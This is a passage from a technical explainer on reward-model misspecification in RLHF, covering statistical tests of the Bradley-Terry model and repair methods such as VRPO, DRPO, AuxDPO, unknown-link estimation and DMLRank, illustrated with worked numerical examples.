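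A larger β makes the bound smaller, partly because it lowers the standard of comparison. The shortfall is measured against the best policy under the same KL penalty, and that policy stays closer to the reference policy as β grows. An algorithm can therefore have almost no shortfall and still produce mediocre responses.

Applying the bound to RLHF would require further steps. The algorithm observes noisy numerical rewards rather than comparisons, and it must be given ζ in advance, although Hong and colleagues outline a way to choose among several candidate values. More seriously, ζ is the worst error over every possible response. Using the worst error removes the need for a coverage factor, but a language model can write so many strange responses that this error may be close to the full range of the reward. The bound would then guarantee almost nothing, even if the reward model were accurate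 on nearly everything the policy writes.

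## Can misspecification be detected and repaired?

If a Bradley-Terry model is correct, the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, predicted win rates match observed ones at every size of reward difference, and the fitted reward approaches the same limit whichever pairs raters see most often. Developers can check these properties, and a violation too large to be due to chance is evidence that the model is wrong. But some of the checks need several votes on the same pair, which most preference data sets lack.

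### Tests that need repeated votes

To test a cycle, developers add up the estimated log-odds around it and compare the sum with its standard error. With n votes on a pair and a win rate of p, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), and the variance of the sum is the total of these variances. Suppose each pair in a triangle gets 100 votes, and the win rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 50% for A over C. The sum is 1.69 with a standard error of 0.37, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the earlier mixture of careful and careless raters, the sum was 1.00, and about 125 votes per pair would detect it 80% of the time.

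Checking triangles is enough if raters compare every pair, but not always if some pairs are missing. If raters compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, the only cycle has four steps, so there is no triangle to check. Okahara and colleagues split the log-odds into differences between scores, circulation around triangles and, when some pairs are missing, circulation around longer cycles that no triangles fill. If each response appears in only one comparison, there are no cycles, and a model with a separate score for each response can fit any set of win rates perfectly.

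Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a formal test of all the compared pairs together. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extended the approach to other link functions. The later test fits the model to half of the votes and measures its errors on the other half. If the first response in a pair wins W of k votes and the model predicts a win rate of p̂, the pair contributes

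$$\frac{W(W-1)}{k(k-1)}-2\hat p\,\frac{W}{k}+\hat p^2.$$

The first term is the share of pairs of votes in which both votes favour the first response. On average it equals the square of the true win rate, so the whole expression averages to the squared error of the prediction. With 7 wins in 10 votes and a prediction of 60%, the expression equals −0.013, because a gap this large between the observed share and the prediction often arises by chance with ten votes. With 70 wins in 100 votes, it equals +0.008. The test leaves out response pairs with only one vote, since the first term would be zero divided by zero.

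The test rejects the model if the sum over pairs is larger than 95% of the sums from data simulated under correct models. When raters compare every pair of n items k times, the test can detect a typical error in the win rates of order $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The test was applied to Chatbot Arena votes, which were repeatedly split at random. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold with small groups of language models, rising to about 60% with 21 models. This is evidence against a single Bradley-Terry scale for many models, but the 60% is not a significance level, since every split reuses the same votes. The analysis also treats "model A shown first" and "model B shown first" as separate comparisons, so a habit of favouring the first answer would count against Bradley-Terry even if voters' preferences between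 models fitted it perfectly.

### Tests that work with one vote per pair

To check calibration, developers group held-out votes from different pairs by predicted reward difference, then compare the predicted and observed win rates in each group. In the earlier example with raters who answer at random 10% of the time, the fitted model predicted win rates of 63.0% for small quality gaps and 96.1% for large ones, while the true rates were 70.8% and 94.8%. With 1,000 held-out votes in each group, the first discrepancy is more than five standard errors and the second is nearly two.

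However, a model can pass this check and still be badly wrong. The model in the earlier length example predicted 50% for every pair, and raters picked the longer response 50% of the time across how-to and yes-or-no questions combined. Checking the two kinds of question separately would reveal the 30-point errors, but developers have to think of splitting the data that way.

Refitting with different weights on the pairs also works with single votes, as long as the weights don't depend on the votes. If the model is correct, the two fits should differ only by sampling error. This test would expose the misspecification in the three-response DPO example, where changing the pair counts reversed the order of the best and middle responses. It would also work in the length example if developers gave how-to questions more weight. But giving extra weight to pairs with large length differences would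 leave the length coefficient at zero, so this test also depends on guessing where the model might fail.

Some misspecification can't be detected with only one vote per pair. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the same response in each pair, but which response they prefer is unrelated to the model's features. With one vote per pair, the votes look like fair coin flips, so a model that predicts 50% everywhere passes the calibration check, and refitting with weights based on its features changes nothing. A second vote on each pair would reveal the problem, because two raters would agree 82% of the time instead of 50%. If only 60% of raters preferred the same response, two raters would agree 52% of the time, and detecting the difference from 50% would take about 5,000 pairs with two votes each.

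Developers could therefore reserve part of their labelling budget for repeated votes on the same pair of responses and for comparing all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. Even then, no test of fit can detect a reward that reproduces the choices exactly but measures the wrong thing.

### Reducing noise without moving the target

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the possibly wrong reward model and try to estimate its projection more precisely. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model q to predict raters' choices. It then fits the reward model by minimising the sum of three terms:

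- the ordinary loss on the observed votes
- minus the average loss on the same pairs if q supplied the votes
- plus the average loss on fresh pairs of responses from the reference policy, again with votes from q.

If the reference policy generated the original responses, the last two terms cancel on average, so the target stays the same. These terms remove the noise that arises because a finite sample contains, by chance, slightly too many pairs that raise the coefficients or slightly too many that lower them.

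This noise can be small: in the earlier example with feature differences of 1 or 3, the mix of pairs contributed only 0.013 of a total variance of 1.063. If both kinds of pair occur for every prompt, a perfect auxiliary model removes this part and lowers the standard error by 0.6%. In the length example, if all length differences are equal, VRPO brings no improvement, because the variation comes from the prompts and VRPO draws fresh responses only to prompts already in the data. The length coefficient also remains zero. Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO reduces the part of the policy's shortfall that comes from variance but leaves the part that comes from the wrong model unchanged.

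The experiments show much larger gains. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and used GPT-4o mini to judge the responses. VRPO's responses beat DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. This version of VRPO used a hinge loss instead of log-loss, but that doesn't explain the result, because DPO did worse with a hinge loss than with its ordinary loss. The improvement on Reddit summaries was modest, perhaps because the recorded reference policy was wrong.

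VRPO's advantage over DPO probably has causes besides lower variance. In a test on film reviews, the simulated raters followed Bradley-Terry and the theory predicted no advantage, yet VRPO still beat DPO. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly. If so, part of the advantage may come from better training rather than robustness to a wrong model.

### Why doubly robust errors multiply

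*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) changes the target from a reward function to a win rate. Its method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), maximizes the probability that the policy's responses beat those of the reference policy, with a KL penalty. This probability is defined even if no reward function fits the votes.

There are two obvious ways to estimate a policy's win rate from old comparisons. One is to predict the votes on its responses with a preference model ĝ, which fails if ĝ is wrong. The other is to weight each old response by w = π/π_ref, the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. This fails if the recorded reference policy is wrong, since developers then use some other weight ŵ. DRPO starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors on actual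 votes z:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat g]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\hat w\,(z-\hat g)\big].$$

Write g for the true choice probability. The true win rate is the average of wg over reference responses, and the model's prediction is the average of wĝ. Subtracting the truth from the corrected estimate leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat w-w)\,(g-\hat g)\big].$$

This is zero if either the weights or the preference model are right, which is what "doubly robust" means.

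For example, suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the new policy always writes A, and raters prefer A to B 70% of the time. If A against itself counts as half a win, the new policy's true win rate is 60%. Now suppose the preference model predicts that A beats B only 60% of the time, and developers believe that the reference policy writes A 40% of the time, so they give A a weight of 2.5 instead of the correct 2.

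| Method | Estimated win rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 55% | −5 points |
| Weighting alone | 75% | +15 points |
| Doubly robust | 61.25% | +1.25 points |

The weight is 25% too high and the model is 5 points too low, so the product of their errors is 1.25 points. If both errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, this product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as fast as ordinary sampling error. If both errors stay large, the estimate does not converge to the true value.

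Xu and colleagues checked this with simulated preferences between film reviews, where they knew the true win rate was 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with an untuned model, or both. Across 500 simulations, the mean squared error fell substantially with more data if at least the preference model or the reference policy was right. When both were wrong, the error hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons.

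On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, DRPO beat seven variants of DPO between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. The highest figure was against IPO, which has the same population objective, so some of the difference may come from tuning. On Anthropic's data, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat standard reinforcement learning 57% of the time but roughly tied with DPO. With a more general preference model, DRPO did best of all the methods on prompts from that data set.

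The method requires the ratio π/π_ref to stay bounded. Weighting one response at a time helps keep the weights smaller. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is 7.3, compared with 54 when developers reweight both responses. Xu and colleagues still clip large weights, which brings back some bias if the preference model is wrong. Developers also give up a reward that they can inspect. A policy that often beats the reference is not necessarily best on average for users with different needs.

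### Giving DPO room to fit

AuxDPO addresses a narrower problem, in which raters follow the Bradley-Terry model but the policy can't represent their reward. Gopalan and colleagues use the fact that when β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, many different rewards lead to the same trained policy. They add auxiliary variables to DPO's implicit reward and restrict them to changes that don't affect the policy two-stage training would produce. The combined reward can then fit the votes without the policy's parameters having to compensate for the misfit.

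Their three-response example shows how this works. The policy's one parameter can only trade the middle response against the best one, so only the difference between those two rewards matters. Adding the same amount c to both, or any amount d to the worst response, leaves the best small change in policy as it was. If the policy's parameter alone gives the middle response an implicit reward of t and the best one −t, the implicit rewards with the auxiliary variables become

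$$\text{middle}: t+c,\qquad \text{best}: -t+c,\qquad \text{worst}: d,$$

and t = −0.5, c = 1.5 and d = 0 give 1, 2 and 0. These are the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 with 1 subtracted from each, which changes no preference. Because the fit is exact, the answer no longer depends on how often raters saw each pair.

This repair is exact only for small changes in the policy. At β = 1, t = −0.5 gives a mean true reward of 2.20, which is better than the starting value of 2.00 but below the 2.42 from training directly on the true reward. The auxiliary variables also leave less information for estimating t. If 90% of comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, those comparisons mostly determine the auxiliary variables, and the estimate of t depends on the few comparisons that involve the best response.

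In tests on language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out preferences more often than DPO. The theory assumes that a single Bradley-Terry reward generated the votes, so it does not cover cyclic preferences or raters with different values.

### Leaving the link function unknown

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the scalar reward but drops the assumption that choice probabilities follow a logistic curve. A rater's probability of choosing one response over another may be any increasing function of the reward difference, and the data determine its shape. This covers raters who share a reward but differ in how carefully they choose, as long as the mix of raters is the same for every prompt.

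Even if the curve can have any shape, varied enough comparisons among at least three responses determine the reward up to its overall scale. Stretching the reward differences can be offset by compressing the curve, but the difference between A and C must still equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Only a uniform stretch preserves this for all the differences. Kallus fixes the scale by choosing in advance how far the policy may move from the reference policy.

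He proposes three ways to train a policy:

- Profiling finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood.
- Orthogonalisation estimates the curve by regressing choices on the policy's implicit reward difference, much like the calibration check. Errors in this curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
- Ranking avoids estimating the curve and compares pairs with each other, favouring policies for which larger implicit differences go with more frequent wins.

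In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs, Kallus gradually moved the true curve away from the logistic one. At the extreme, the better response had only a 56% chance of winning when the reward difference was 1, but a 94% chance when it was 2. DPO and the ranking method, which in practice used a logistic approximation, both got worse as the curve became less logistic. Profiling was stable but less accurate, and orthogonalisation was best throughout. These results come from a small neural network with ten possible actions, and the policy class included the optimal policy by design.

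Avoiding the curve can require a lot more data. For one fairly complex class of policies, the guaranteed error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ with orthogonalisation and as $n^{-1/12}$ with ranking, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with orthogonalisation and 4,096 times as much with ranking.

The comparisons also have to be varied. In the earlier example where raters valued style and safety equally, half of the comparisons were between responses that differed by 1 unit of style, and half were between responses that differed by 3 units of safety. Raters chose the better response in 74.1% of the style comparisons and 75.0% of the safety comparisons. If the curve is unknown, any weight on safety above a third of the weight on style can explain both figures. To determine the weights more precisely, developers would have to add comparisons in which one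 response is better on style and the other is better on safety.

### Estimating the probabilities first

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* separates estimation from ranking. Its method, DMLRank, can use any machine-learning model to estimate the probability that one language model beats another on a given prompt. It then converts these probabilities into scores with a formula chosen in advance and averages the scores over prompts. The formula could be a Bradley-Terry projection, the Borda count, or rank centrality. Rank centrality scores each language model by the share of time a random walk spends on it, where the walk moves to each rival in proportion to how often that rival beats the current model.

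Xing's reversed-ranking example shows that the ranking can depend on the formula. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. The Bradley-Terry projection and the Borda count both put B first. Rank centrality puts A first because its imagined rater spends 39% of the time on A and 35% on B. All three formulas use the same probabilities, so more data can't settle which ranking is right.

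Putting estimated probabilities directly into the formula would carry their errors into the scores. DMLRank adds a correction based on the observed votes and the probability of selecting each pair, which allows valid confidence intervals even with a flexible model or a biased AI judge. It assumes that every pair of models has some chance of being selected and that, given the prompt, selection doesn't depend on how the rater would vote. It also needs a fixed, fairly short list of items, so it works for a leaderboard but doesn't provide a reward for an unseen response.

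### Dropping the single score

General preference models, which Munos and colleagues recommend, can represent cyclic preferences but need more data than a reward model. They also take more computation to use. Scoring 16 candidates takes 16 evaluations of a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 120 evaluations of a model that reads both responses. Representing each response by several numbers instead of one reduces the computation, but Okahara and colleagues point out that such representations are hard to interpret.

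Okahara and colleagues' model gives each item an ordinary score and adds a separate cyclic part. For 100 items, this means 99 free score differences and 4,851 cyclic quantities. A prior distribution pulls the cyclic quantities towards zero unless the data support them, and known features of each pair can explain some of the cycles. The output includes the probability that a consistent ranking exists, along with a coarser ranking that leaves uncertain items tied. Okahara and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and on dominance contests between animals. Because the model has one term for every pair of items, it would not extend to new responses without further assumptions.

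### Matching repairs to failures

| Failure | Repairs that address it | What they still require |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link function | Unknown-link methods, DMLRank | A shared reward for unknown-link methods, a short list of items for DMLRank |
| Policy can't express the reward | AuxDPO | Bradley-Terry raters and small policy changes |
| Raters want different things | None, if the goal is mean utility | Richer feedback or repeated votes from the same people |
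| Cycles | General preference models, DRPO, DMLRank | A choice of what to optimise or report |
| Some pairs sampled too often | DRPO, DMLRank | Coverage, and accurate sampling or choice probabilities |

VRPO is not in the table because it only reduces noise in the estimates and doesn't correct any of these errors. A larger reward model can help if the original lacked important features, but it can't represent cyclic preferences.

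The guarantees for VRPO, DRPO, AuxDPO, DMLRank and Kallus's unknown-link methods assume independent comparisons or pair counts fixed in advance. Their main experiments used fixed data sets or simulations without feedback from earlier votes. Makur and Singh's test lets developers check the result after every new round of votes without raising the false-alarm rate, but the set of compared pairs must not depend on earlier answers.

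Some of the arguments should extend to adaptive collection. If developers record the propensity at each step and fit the preference model only to earlier votes, DRPO's correction still has the right average given the past, for the same reason that inverse-propensity weighting works. Confidence intervals would also need the stability conditions or variance adjustments discussed earlier. Sargent and colleagues' method for ranking language models uses a similar correction, and its theorem does cover adaptive collection. Because later comparisons depend on earlier votes, developers would have to split the data by time rather than at random.

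Rater drift is harder to repair, and a doubly robust correction can make the estimate worse. In the earlier example, raters preferred A to B 90% of the time in spring and 30% in autumn. A preference model that correctly predicts 30% for autumn is 30 points too low on the pooled votes, so the correction raises its estimate to 60%, the average of the two seasons. To estimate current preferences, developers have to restrict the correction to recent votes or model how preferences change over time.
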